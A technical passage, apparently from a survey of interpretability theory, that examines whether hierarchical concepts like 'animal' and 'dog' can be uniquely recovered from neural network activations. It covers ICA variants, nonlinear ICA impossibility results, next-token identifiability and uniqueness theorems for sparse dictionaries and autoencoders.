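The true codes in the "animal" and "dog" example are correlated, so they violate pairwise mean independence, which implies zero correlation. Subtracting half the parent from the child removes the correlation but satisfies only one of the two conditions for the pair. The remainder is −½ or ½ with equal probability when an animal is present and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is zero whether or not an animal is present. The other condition fails because the parent's expected value depends on the remainder,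 which is 0 only when there is no animal.

Ribot and colleagues give an example of a tree in which each node multiplies its parent's value by an independent random factor with mean zero. The values at the leaves are pairwise mean independent even though they share ancestors. However, these values must be negative on some inputs, and the result covers only the leaves. The result could apply to "dog" and "cat" as signed quantities, but not to a dictionary that also includes their parent, "animal".

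### Independent groups of concepts

Another model allows any dependence within a group of concepts and requires independence only between groups. "Animal", "dog" and "cat" could form one group and "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" another. Cardoso introduced this model as multidimensional ICA, also known as independent subspace analysis, and *Copula Component Analysis* describes it. Garrote-López and Stephenson study its identifiability algebraically in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024).

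Under the two requirements from the intersection theorem, such a model can determine at most the subspace that each group spans. Let D_g contain the atoms of one group and z_g their coefficients. For any invertible matrix B, we can replace them with D_g B⁻¹ and B z_g without changing the activations, and the new coefficients are still independent of the other groups' coefficients. A researcher could therefore learn that three directions belong together without learning which one is "animal" or whether the group contains a hierarchy. This result would resemble the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable SAE atoms lie in subspaces that recur across training runs.

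The groups may also be very large. Every descendant of "animal" depends on "animal", so a whole taxonomy must be in one group. If animals tend to appear with farms and forests, those concepts must be in the group too.

### Tree-dependent component analysis

To learn anything about the structure inside a group, one has to restrict the dependence. Bach and Jordan (2013), in *Tree-dependent Component Analysis*, assume that the concepts form a tree and that each one depends on the rest only through its neighbours. Their method searches for the tree and the dictionary together by minimizing

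I(z₁, …, zₘ) − (the sum of I(zᵤ, zᵥ) over all edges of the tree)

where I denotes mutual information. The first term measures the total dependence among the concepts, and the sum measures the dependence that the edges explain. The difference is zero exactly when the tree accounts for everything. For a fixed dictionary, the best tree is the one whose edges have the largest total mutual information, which a fast algorithm by Chow and Liu can find. The method alternates between this step and adjusting the dictionary by gradient descent.

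Bach and Jordan point out an ambiguity that ordinary ICA does not have. A leaf affects the model only through its distribution given its parent. Adding a multiple of the parent's coefficient to the leaf's therefore leaves the quality of the fit unchanged. In terms of atoms,

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = z₁(d₁ − μd₂) + (z₂ + μz₁)d₂

for any μ. The child's atom stays the same and the parent's atom changes, whereas in NMF the parent's atom stays the same and the child's changes. To choose a solution, Bach and Jordan add a penalty on correlation between neighbours. In the "animal" and "dog" example, removing the correlation by this substitution gives μ = −½ and the dictionary in the kurtosis row of the table.

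The model places no constraints on a single parent and child, because any two variables form a valid tree. Larger trees do impose constraints, and this ambiguity affects only their leaves. If "dog" lies between "animal" and "poodle", the ambiguity affects "poodle" but not "dog". Bach and Jordan list this ambiguity alongside reordering and rescaling, but listing these ambiguities does not prove that there are no others.

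Real taxonomies also tend to violate the tree assumption. If "dog" and "cat" are both children of "animal", the model requires them to be independent among animals. If half of the animals were dogs and a quarter were cats, an eighth would have to be both. Siblings that exclude each other are directly dependent, so a tree of "is a" relations is usually not a tree in Bach and Jordan's sense.

### Restricting how concepts affect the input

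The relaxations above enlarge the set of allowed concept distributions. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, allow any distribution and instead restrict how concepts produce images. They also use information about how the network's activations respond to small changes in each pixel.

Leemann and colleagues' stronger assumption is that each concept affects a separate set of pixels in any given image, as a bird's wings and head do, though the sets may differ between images. The activations x must be an invertible linear function of the concepts, and the network must ignore image changes that no concept could cause. They then look for an invertible matrix M such that the entries of Mx respond to disjoint sets of pixels, a method they call disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA). If an entry mixed two concepts, it would respond to the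 pixels of both, and no other entry could use either concept. Since there are K entries and K concepts, each entry must therefore contain exactly one concept.

Their weaker assumption, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), allows the pixel sets to overlap but requires the concepts' effects on the image to be orthogonal. Orthogonality is not quite enough to make the concepts unique because, for example, a sky divided into left and right halves could equally be divided into upper and lower halves. The theorem therefore also requires that the relative strengths of the concepts' effects differ between two images.

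Leemann and colleagues trained and analysed over 300 embedding spaces (the activation spaces of image networks). They first confirmed the theory on two artificial datasets. DMA recovered the concepts perfectly when the pixel sets were disjoint but the effects had equal strength, and IMA did so when the sets overlapped but the strengths varied. The other method failed each time, as predicted.

The main experiments used images of simple 3D shapes with six varying properties, such as wall colour and object size. The researchers correlated one pair of properties at a time, trained four kinds of variational autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images), and applied each method to the trained networks. They scored recovery from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each direction predicts exactly one true property and vice versa. DMA had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of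 autoencoder and correlated pair.

DMA's largest improvement over the autoencoder's original axes was 29%, from 0.497 to 0.641. ICA scored 0.574 in the same setting, so DMA's advantage over ICA was about 12%. In the one exception, the original axes scored 0.712 and DMA scored 0.556.

ICA did much better when its assumptions held. On an image classifier trained on uncorrelated properties, it scored 0.652 and DMA scored 0.369. When two properties were fairly strongly correlated, ICA dropped to 0.311 and DMA scored 0.392. A test on bird photographs produced interpretable concepts, such as one running from black to white plumage, but there were no true concepts to compare them with.

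These experiments support the claim that restrictions on the mixing process can compensate for dependence. They do not test hierarchies, because the correlations made some combinations of properties rare but none impossible. DMA's assumption also fails for a parent and child, since "animal" and "dog" affect the same pixels. IMA could in principle allow this overlap, but it relies on derivatives, which require concepts that can vary by small amounts, and an animal either is a dog or isn't.

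## Impossibility results for nonlinear mixing and the assumptions that avoid them

The uniqueness theorems for NMF and linear ICA assume that a network adds concepts together, so that x = Dz. Nonlinear ICA instead looks for independent concepts when x = f(z), where the mixing map f can be any smooth invertible function. Some of the resulting ambiguity is harmless, because stretching each concept's scale separately changes only its units. But infinitely many unrelated sets of independent concepts also fit the data perfectly, so independence no longer determines the concepts as it determines the dictionary in linear ICA.

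### Independent factors from any continuous data

Darmois found the basic construction in the early 1950s. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing map is unrestricted, and their journal article of 1999 became the standard reference. For two activations x₁ and x₂ with a joint probability density, the construction has two steps:

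1. Replace x₁ with y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), its rank among all inputs on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Replace x₂ with y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), its rank among the inputs that have the same x₁.

Within any group of inputs that share a value of x₁, the ranks y₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distribution of y₂ is therefore the same whatever x₁ is, so y₂ is independent of y₁. If the density is positive, we can also recover x₁ and x₂ from the ranks. With more dimensions, we rank each activation among the inputs that have the same values for all earlier activations.

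These steps don't depend on how the data arose. Applying any invertible function to the activations before ranking them would give a different set of independent factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that independence alone would allow us to call any observed variable an independent component. In a network, any single neuron would then qualify as a concept. Non-Gaussianity, which makes linear ICA identifiable, doesn't help here because we can convert the ranks to any distribution.

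### A rotation that depends on distance

A second construction shows that wrong answers can look the same as the right one. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussian concepts, and let r = √(z₁² + z₂²) be the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. The construction rotates each point about the origin by an angle θ(r) that depends on this distance.

In polar coordinates the map sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + θ(r)). It preserves areas and each point's distance from the origin, so it leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, as the fixed rotations in linear ICA do. The original and rotated pairs are both independent standard Gaussians, and the rotated pair produces the same activations if we adjust f to undo the rotation.

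Yet the two answers give different concepts. If θ(r) = 90° × r, raising the first concept from 1 to 2 to 3 while the second stays at 0 moves the new coordinates from (0, 1) to (−2, 0) to (0, −3). A change in one original concept therefore traces a spiral in the new coordinates, and both new concepts vary along it.

The same trick works for other distributions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) converts each concept to a Gaussian through its ranks, rotates the Gaussians, then converts back. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) works directly on a uniform distribution over a square, rotating points inside a disc by an angle that shrinks to zero at the disc's edge and leaving the rest of the square unchanged. This example refuted a published theorem that concepts are identifiable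 if the range of each one does not depend on the values of the others. The researchers who published the theorem then added an assumption.

### Flat and hierarchical descriptions of the same activations

Gresele and colleagues note in passing that the first construction yields independent components even when the true sources are dependent. Independent components have no hierarchy among them, so the construction turns any hierarchical model into a flat one.

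Suppose the strength a of "animal" is uniform between 0 and 1, and the strength c of "dog" is uniform between 0 and a. This is a graded form of activation implication, because "dog" can never be stronger than "animal". One neuron records a and another records c. Ranking a first and then c gives the factors

y₁ = a,  y₂ = c/a

which are independent and uniform. Ranking c first and then a gives two others, also independent and uniform:

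y₁′ = c(1 − ln c),  y₂′ = 1 − ln a / ln c.

| a ("animal") | c ("dog") | (y₁, y₂) | (y₁′, y₂′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | (0.80, 0.50) | (0.77, 0.76) |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | (0.80, 0.25) | (0.52, 0.86) |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.40, 0.50) | (0.52, 0.43) |

Only "dog" changes between the first two rows, which alters one factor in the first flat description and both in the second. Only "animal" changes between the last two rows, which alters both factors in the first flat description and one in the second. We cannot tell the hierarchical description and the two flat ones apart, however much data we collect on the two neurons.

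Conversely, a nonlinear method could find a perfect hierarchy where none exists. If the network really uses two independent concepts y₁ and y₂, we can define a = y₁ and c = y₁y₂ and report a as the parent and c as the child. We also cannot dismiss the wrong description as too contrived, since the first flat model only multiplies two numbers.

Concepts that are strictly on or off are an exception. A nested pair of such concepts has three possible states (neither, "animal" alone, or both), while two independent binary factors have four, so there is no one-to-one map between the two sets of states. But any continuous variation in the activations can restore the density that the construction needs, and the exception then no longer holds.

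When the mixing map is unrestricted, every smooth invertible re-description satisfies the first requirement of the intersection theorem, so only the distribution of the concepts can rule any of them out. The impossibility results don't contradict the results for x = Dz, but they show how much those results depend on linearity, which is still a hypothesis for real networks.

### The 2019 theorem and experiment

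*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) brought these two-decade-old results to the attention of deep learning researchers. Many groups were then training variational autoencoders to produce "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's shape or position.

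The theorem shows that, for two or more independent factors z with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of z unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. Even if a method recovers z perfectly, the same data could equally have come from one of the transformed versions of z, and the method's answer is completely entangled with respect to that version.

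Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using 50 random seeds for each combination of six methods, six regularization strengths and seven image datasets with known factors. The choice of seed and regularization strength mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset.

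The theorem is consistent with a method succeeding when its inductive biases happen to match the data, as Locatello and colleagues note, so it does not predict these failures. The experiment is separate evidence that the biases of those six methods did not reliably match the data, even on simple artificial images. The methods are now old, but choosing a model without labels is just as difficult for sparse autoencoders.

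The theorem covered only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to others. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved that the problem remains for any fixed distribution of the hidden variables, even when they depend on each other, as concepts in a hierarchy do. A researcher who knew the exact joint distribution of "dog" and "animal" could still convert the pair to independent factors, mix them and convert them back without changing that distribution. Theorems about identifiable latent hierarchies therefore need further assumptions too.

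Research since then has mostly added two kinds of assumptions. Some researchers use extra information, such as time, labels, several views of the same object or deliberate interventions. Others restrict the mixing map.

### Auxiliary variables and time

Khemakhem and colleagues assume that we observe a second variable u alongside each x, and that the distribution of the concepts depends on u. This variable might be a class label, a time index or the source of a document. The concepts must be independent among inputs with the same u, and the mixing map must be the same for all inputs.

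Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch why this helps. Suppose that, up to constants, the log-density of concept i under condition u is bᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵢ(u)qᵢ(zᵢ), where only λᵢ depends on u. The log-density of the activations is then

log p(x | u) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵢ(u)qᵢ(zᵢ)] + log |det J(x)|

where J contains the derivatives of the inverse of f. The last term holds everything awkward about the nonlinear map, but it doesn't depend on u. Subtracting the same equation for a reference condition u₀ removes it:

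log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)] qᵢ(zᵢ) + constant.

The data determine the left side, so any rival explanation must produce the same values from its own concepts. With n concepts and at least n + 1 sufficiently different conditions, solving these equations shows that the rival qᵢ are linear functions of the true ones. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the matrix relating them is often just a reordering, provided that u changes more than the concepts' averages. We then recover each concept up to the function qᵢ, which in the simplest models means recovering only its square.

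In text, u could be the language, website, genre or author. A thousand concepts would need at least 1,001 conditions with linearly independent effects, which a large corpus could plausibly supply. The concepts must also be independent within each condition, which is harder to satisfy. A dog is an animal in both a cooking blog and a veterinary journal, so no choice of source makes "dog" and "animal" independent. Conditioning on whether an animal is present would make them independent, because "animal" would then be constant, but this requires supplying the parent concept as a label. It would also break the formula for the density, which gives a concept the same range under every condition, because "dog" is impossible when no animal is present.

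Independently modulated component analysis, an extension that Hyvärinen and colleagues describe, is more promising. It lets the concepts depend on each other as long as the dependence does not vary with u. "Every dog is an animal" is such a dependence, since the rule could belong to the fixed part of the model while the frequencies of dogs and other animals vary between sources. One could then look for activation implication among the recovered concepts. The main obstacle is that the theory assumes the concepts have densities, and concepts that are exactly zero on most inputs do not.

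Time can play a similar role. If concepts are independent of each other both at the same moment and across any delay, each delay adds constraints that the ranking construction does not satisfy in general. Language models process tokens in order, so time-ordered data are available. But a passage about a dog keeps both "dog" and "animal" active for many tokens, and the two are dependent at every delay.

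### Restricting the mixing map

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* notes that many problems have no auxiliary variable. The alternative is to restrict the mixing maps. Allowing only linear maps is the extreme case, and several groups have looked for larger classes that still give a unique answer.

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA), the orthogonality condition that Leemann and colleagues applied to image networks, comes from Gresele and colleagues. Their motivation comes from the example of voices and microphones. Speakers do not normally choose where to stand by calculating how the others' voices will reach the microphones, so the effects of different speakers on the recordings should be unrelated. Gresele and colleagues translate this into geometry. The effect of concept i is the vector of derivatives ∂f/∂zᵢ, and they measure departures from orthogonality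 at each point by

Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J_f|

where J_f is the matrix with these vectors as columns. The measure compares the volume of a rectangular box with that of the slanted box that the vectors actually span. It is zero if the vectors are orthogonal and positive otherwise.

This condition excludes every solution from the ranking construction, unless the activations were already independent. In such a solution, x₁ depends only on y₁, x₂ only on y₁ and y₂, and so on, which makes the matrix of derivatives triangular. A triangular invertible matrix with orthogonal columns must be diagonal. Each activation would then depend on a single factor, so the activations would be independent.

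For the flat model of "animal" and "dog", with x = (y₁, y₁y₂), the effects of y₁ and y₂ are (1, y₂) and (0, y₁). Their inner product is y₁y₂, which is positive, so IMA correctly rejects this description. In the true description, each concept affects its own neuron, so the effects are orthogonal. But IMA is assumed in addition to independence, and the true "animal" and "dog" are dependent, so the two assumptions together reject the hierarchical description as well. Keeping orthogonality and dropping independence leaves too much freedom. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, note that even for maps that preserve all local distances, a much stricter class, the concepts are then unique only up to a linear map and a shift.

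Excluding known counterexamples does not prove uniqueness either. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) shows that conformal maps, which preserve all angles locally, give a unique answer under mild conditions. There are few such maps when there are as many activations as concepts and at least three of each, but the class is richer when activations outnumber concepts. For the larger class in which only the concepts' effects must be orthogonal, the paper proves a weaker, local form of uniqueness and leaves full uniqueness open. Maps that preserve volume do not guarantee even local uniqueness. The distance-dependent rotation suggests why, since it preserves volume and composing it with any volume-preserving map gives another.

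In Gresele and colleagues' simulations, a penalty on the IMA measure brought trained models closer to the true sources. Most models fitted the data well with or without the penalty, so fit would not have revealed the difference. The true maps in these tests were conformal, so the assumption held exactly.

A small group of concepts could conceivably have orthogonal effects on activations. The concepts in an SAE dictionary cannot, because there are more of them than dimensions, and a space has no more mutually orthogonal directions than dimensions. The other results in this literature have a similar limit, since they recover at most as many concepts as there are dimensions.

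### Concepts that affect different neurons

Matthes and colleagues make no assumption about whether concepts are statistically independent. They distinguish concepts by which observed coordinates they affect and how, and offer several versions of the idea. If we treat neurons as the coordinates, the main ones are:

- No neuron responds to two concepts.
- Two concepts may share neurons, but neither affects all the neurons that the other affects.
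- The true concepts have the fewest neuron-concept connections, and any mixture of them would need more.
- The effect of one concept does not depend on the level of another.

For each version, a learned representation with the same property provably recovers the true concepts locally, up to rescaling and order, though the second and fourth versions need further conditions. The second and third versions are forms of sparse mechanisms, which earlier researchers usually combined with the assumption that concepts are independent. Under mild conditions on the range of the concepts, the results also hold globally.

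The theorems require that each concept can vary a little in either direction from any allowed point. On-off concepts don't meet this requirement, but the graded example does. Its allowed region, 0 < c < a < 1, is a triangle without its edges, and from any point inside it we can change "animal" or "dog" slightly. The dependence between the two concepts does not matter, which is unusual and makes the approach attractive for hierarchies. However, inputs about other animals are excluded because c is exactly zero for them, which puts them on an edge of the triangle.

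The approach also favours the right side in the contest between nested coding and absorption. Return to the three inputs with p = (1, 0, 0), c₁ = (0, 1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 0, 1):

| | Nonzero entries in the dictionary | Nonzero entries in the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Nested coding (p, c₁, c₂) | 3 | 5 |
| Absorption (p, p + c₁, p + c₂) | 5 | 3 |

As before, preferring sparse codes selects absorption, while preferring a sparse dictionary selects nested coding. Suppose the network uses nested coding, with separate neurons for "animal" and for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. Mixing the parent into the child's atom then makes the two atoms share a neuron, which the first version forbids.

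It is doubtful that networks keep parents and refinements on separate neurons. There is no obvious reason for concepts to align with individual coordinates of a residual stream, and the first three versions fail if every atom has nonzero entries everywhere. The outputs of a ReLU layer are a better candidate. The fourth version is of little use under the linear model, because every dictionary adds up effects without interactions, including all the wrong ones of the form DQ. Matthes and colleagues therefore require a kind of separability in the concepts' higher-order effects, which is close to an earlier requirement of sufficient nonlinearity.

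Their experiments used artificial data with two, three or five groups of variables. Training with a penalty on shared coordinates recovered the groups when the overlap was small, but got stuck in bad solutions more often as the overlap grew. The experiments did not include activations from trained language models.

### What next-token training determines

The results so far treat activations as data from an unknown source. We know more than that about a language model, because its training objective ties the final layer to the probabilities of the next token. Let s be a text and x its final-layer activation vector. As in Park and colleagues' derivation, where g(y) is the vector of token y, the log-odds between two tokens are

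log p(y₁ | s) − log p(y₀ | s) = x · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) adds a diversity condition from nonlinear ICA to this equation. If x has n entries, the condition requires n + 1 tokens for which the n differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. The n log-odds then give n independent equations for the entries of x, so the token probabilities determine x once we know the token vectors. The condition is plausible because Gemma-2B, for example, would need only 2,049 suitable tokens from its large vocabulary, and random initialization makes an exact linear dependence practically impossible.

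If two models have activation vectors of the same length, satisfy this condition for the same tokens and match the true probabilities exactly, solving the equations for each shows that a single invertible matrix converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's. This rules out twists and other nonlinear ambiguities between them, but leaves the matrix Q that made x = Dz ambiguous. The argument covers only the final layer, and real models match the true probabilities only approximately.

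Liu and colleagues go further and relate x to concepts. They assume that discrete hidden concepts generate both the text and the next token, with any dependence among the concepts, including a hierarchy. Call a complete assignment of values to all the concepts a configuration k. If the next token depends on the text only through the concepts, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | s) = log p(y | k) + log p(k | s) − log p(k | s, y)

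for every configuration that is possible given the text. Averaging over k with weights p(k | y) turns the first term into a constant for each token. The second becomes a weighted sum of log p(k | s), the log-posteriors of the configurations, meaning the logarithms of their probabilities given the text. If the third term is negligible, solving for x yields

x ≈ A · [log p(k | s)]ₖ + b

with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. The activation vector is then approximately a linear mixture of log-posteriors. This would explain why researchers find concepts as directions. If two texts differ in one binary concept, such as the gender of a person, the difference between their activations points along roughly the same line whatever else the texts contain.

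The assumptions that make the third term negligible are less mild than Liu and colleagues suggest. One is that the text and the next token together almost determine the configuration. Another is that the chosen tokens occur with nearly the same configurations. A third is that replacing one chosen token with another changes log p(k | s, y) by at most δ, a number that tends to zero.

Taken literally, this third assumption is very strong because its formula covers every configuration. By Bayes' rule, it implies that the log-odds between two of the tokens differ by at most 2δ between configurations, and therefore between texts. But these log-odds determine x, and in a working model they vary a great deal. Liu and colleagues' explanation suggests that they mean only the relevant configurations, which would make the assumption weaker. Even so, the diversity condition and the equation for log-odds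 are better supported than the link to concepts.

The experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test it closely. In simulations with random causal graphs, a linear classifier identified the hidden concepts more accurately when the observed data contained more information about them. Each concept in these graphs had a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 whatever its parents were, so no concept implied another. To test real models, Liu and colleagues used pairs of texts that differ in only one of 27 binary concepts. They compared each concept's average direction of change with the weights of linear classifiers trained for each concept. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each direction matched its own concept's classifier and mostly did not match the others. This supports the claim that concepts have linear directions, but it is weak evidence about log-posteriors, since many other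 quantities could vary along the same directions.

### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replace configurations with individual concepts, which makes the result much more practical. Twenty binary concepts have over a million configurations but only 40 separate values. The new theorem states that

x ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | s), log p(z₂ | s), …] + b

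where each log p(zᵢ | s) stands for the list of log-posteriors of all the values that concept i can take. It keeps the diversity condition, requires the text alone to almost determine the concepts, and again assumes that different tokens go with similar concepts.

Finding the concepts requires undoing the mixing by A, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge has many solutions. They add a sparsity assumption, so the uniqueness comes from sparsity and not from next-token training. A log-posterior near zero means a probability near one, which marks a concept as present, so it would make no sense to penalize log-posteriors that are large in magnitude. Their method, ConCA, instead penalizes a smooth approximation of the exponentials of the log-posteriors, which are the probabilities. On a sentence about a dog, this penalty would apply to both "animal" and "dog", so the incentive towards absorption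 may return. The experiments do not examine this.

ConCA did match labelled concepts better than SAEs on the same 27 concepts, as measured by how well the learned coefficients correlated with the output of supervised classifiers. The best version of ConCA scored about 0.70 to 0.80 across Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, while SAEs scored about 0.60 to 0.70. ConCA also often did better on 113 classification tasks with few training examples, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results are encouraging for concept extraction, but they are not evidence for or against recovering hierarchies, because the test covered only 27 concepts and none was a parent of another.

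### A parent's log-probability is not a sum

Log-posteriors create a problem for hierarchies because they do not add the way probabilities do. Suppose that "dog" and "cat" are mutually exclusive and are the only animals. If their probabilities given a text are 0.3 and 0.2, then the probability of "animal" is their sum, 0.5. But the natural logarithms of 0.3 and 0.2, which are −1.20 and −1.61, do not sum to the logarithm of 0.5, which is −0.69.

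No choice of weights repairs this. Suppose that

log p(animal) = α log p(dog) + β log p(cat) + γ

held for every text. Swapping the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" leaves their sum unchanged, so α = β. Halving both halves the sum, so α + β = 1. Both weights are therefore ½, which makes the parent's probability proportional to √(p(dog) · p(cat)). To turn 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.5, the constant of proportionality must be about 2.04. But for a text that gives "dog" 0.49 and "cat" 0.01, the formula then yields 0.14 instead of 0.5.

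Even when a text makes the species obvious, the parent's log-probability is not a linear function of the children's log-probabilities. One child is then far more probable than the others, so the parent's log-probability is approximately the maximum of the children's, and a maximum is not linear.

If activations are linear mixtures of log-posteriors, a method that computes the coefficient for "animal" as a weighted sum of the coefficients for "dog" and "cat" will get it wrong, even if it recovers the other two perfectly. A linear classifier for "animal" may still work well, because it only has to put most texts on the correct side of a boundary.

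The theory permits treating "animal" as a separate concept instead, with its own columns in A, but gives no reason to do so. A flat model has one concept, "species", with the values dog, cat and none. A hierarchical model has separate concepts for "animal", "dog" and "cat", but only three configurations are possible, and they correspond one-to-one with the flat model's three values. Both models assign the same probability to every text and every next token. A network trained to predict tokens therefore has the same optimal final layer in either case, so we cannot tell from its activations there which model produced the text.

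## Uniqueness of sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing, has uniqueness theorems for such dictionaries, unlike the theory of NMF and linear ICA. These theorems assume that only a few atoms are active on each input and that the active atoms occur in varied combinations. A hierarchy rules out some of the combinations that the proofs need.

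### Why large dictionaries need sparse codes

Suppose the activation vector x has n entries and D has m > n atoms. The atoms are then linearly dependent, so Dv = 0 for some nonzero v, and the codes z and z + v produce the same x. Knowing D exactly is therefore not enough to determine the code from x. For example, with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (1, 1) has the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), among others.

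Allowing at most k active atoms per input can remove this ambiguity. Two such codes differ in at most 2k entries, so different codes always produce different activations if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. This is called the spark condition. The three atoms above satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2. If they represent "animal", the refinement for "dog", and the absorbed atom "animal plus dog", then with k = 2 a dog can be coded by either the first two atoms together or the third alone.

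Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary avoids such coincidences and satisfies the spark condition when n ≥ 2k. But real reconstructions are inexact, so nearly dependent atoms cause problems too. Two quantities measure how close a dictionary of unit-length atoms comes to such dependence.

Mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. The restricted isometry property (RIP) concerns larger sets of atoms. It holds at level δ if

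(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s active atoms. If it holds for s = 2k with δ < 1, then ‖Dz − Dz′‖² ≥ (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² for any two codes with at most k active atoms, so similar activations must have similar codes.

Coherence is easy to compute, and δ is at most (s − 1)μ, but this bound is too weak for large dictionaries. Any 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so the bound cannot guarantee unique codes for k above 15, and SAEs of this size often use a larger k. Checking the RIP directly is NP-hard.

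Neither the coherence nor δ excludes hierarchies. If a parent is orthogonal to its refinement, nested coding does not increase the coherence. If p and c are orthogonal and equally long, an absorbed atom p + c has a cosine of 0.71 with p, so δ is at least 0.71 but can still be below one. The difficulty with hierarchies comes from the supports.

### What the classical theorems ask of the supports

Learning the dictionary together with the codes is harder. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the spark condition still guarantees uniqueness if the data include enough varied inputs for every possible support of k atoms. Inputs that share a support S span a k-dimensional subspace. Any other dictionary has finitely many supports, so with enough inputs, at least k of them must also share a support S′ in that dictionary.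 The atoms in S and those in S′ then span the same subspace. Matching the subspaces for all supports also matches the individual atoms, because each atom lies in the intersection of several subspaces.

With three atoms and k = 2, nine random inputs are enough, three for each pair of atoms. But 4,096 atoms with k = 40 have about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports, too many for any dataset to cover. In a hierarchy, even unlimited data would not cover every support, because no input contains "dog" without "animal".

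Garfinkle and Hillar need far fewer supports. They require the singleton intersection property, which means that the supports containing a given atom have no other atom in common. As few as m supports can satisfy it, such as all runs of k neighbours when the atoms are arranged in a circle. Their theorem also holds with noise, and the error in the atoms is proportional to the noise. It still requires an enormous number of inputs per support, though their simulations on small cases succeeded with a small fraction of that. A parent and child violate the property because every support that contains "dog" also contains "animal". Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient and leave open which ones are necessary.

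If the active atoms are random, much less data is enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) studies square, invertible dictionaries of n atoms in which each coefficient is nonzero independently with the same small probability. It proves that on the order of n log n inputs determine the dictionary with high probability. When each input has only a few active atoms, this is about the number needed for every atom to be active at least once. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm, which needs more data and works when an input has at most about √n active atoms.

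The proof treats each atom's coefficients across all inputs as a row of the code matrix. The rows of any alternative code matrix are linear combinations of the true rows. Combining rows whose nonzero entries are mostly in different positions produces more nonzero entries than a single row has, so the true rows are the sparsest possible.

Nested supports undermine this step. In a dataset of one unspecified animal and one dog, the "animal" row is (1, 1) and the "dog" row is (0, 1). Their difference, (1, 0), is sparser than the "animal" row, so a search for the two sparsest independent rows returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose atoms are "animal" and "animal plus dog". The criterion that guarantees recovery for independent concepts therefore produces absorption when concepts are nested.

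*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a uniqueness theorem for SAEs that assumes even greater sparsity. Under a condition on the angles between atoms, the true atoms are the unique optimum of a simplified SAE in the limit where inputs almost never contain more than one concept. Under nested coding, however, a dog input always contains at least two concepts.

### When two trained autoencoders must agree

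Nelson and colleagues, who treat stability as a prerequisite for recovery, bring this theory closer to the SAEs that researchers actually train. Let f and f′ be the encoders of two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution, and let D and D′ be their dictionaries. The SAE design is nearly identifiable if a single matrix Π, which reorders the atoms and may flip their signs, gives

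‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

for small ε₁ and ε₂. The definition covers both codes and dictionaries, and it makes no reference to the true concepts.

Their first theorem shows why the codes need a separate condition. In two dimensions, consider the four unit-length atoms

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (0, 1),  d₃ = (1, ½)/√1.25,  d₄ = (½, 1)/√1.25.

The vector (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂, and it also equals about 0.75(d₃ + d₄). Two SAEs could share this dictionary, reconstruct equally well, and still use different atoms for the same input. The general construction extends this example to k active atoms by placing every atom in one k-dimensional subspace. The theorem proves that stable dictionaries do not guarantee stable codes. But a trained SAE is unlikely to learn such a dictionary, so the theorem is weak evidence that this problem is common.

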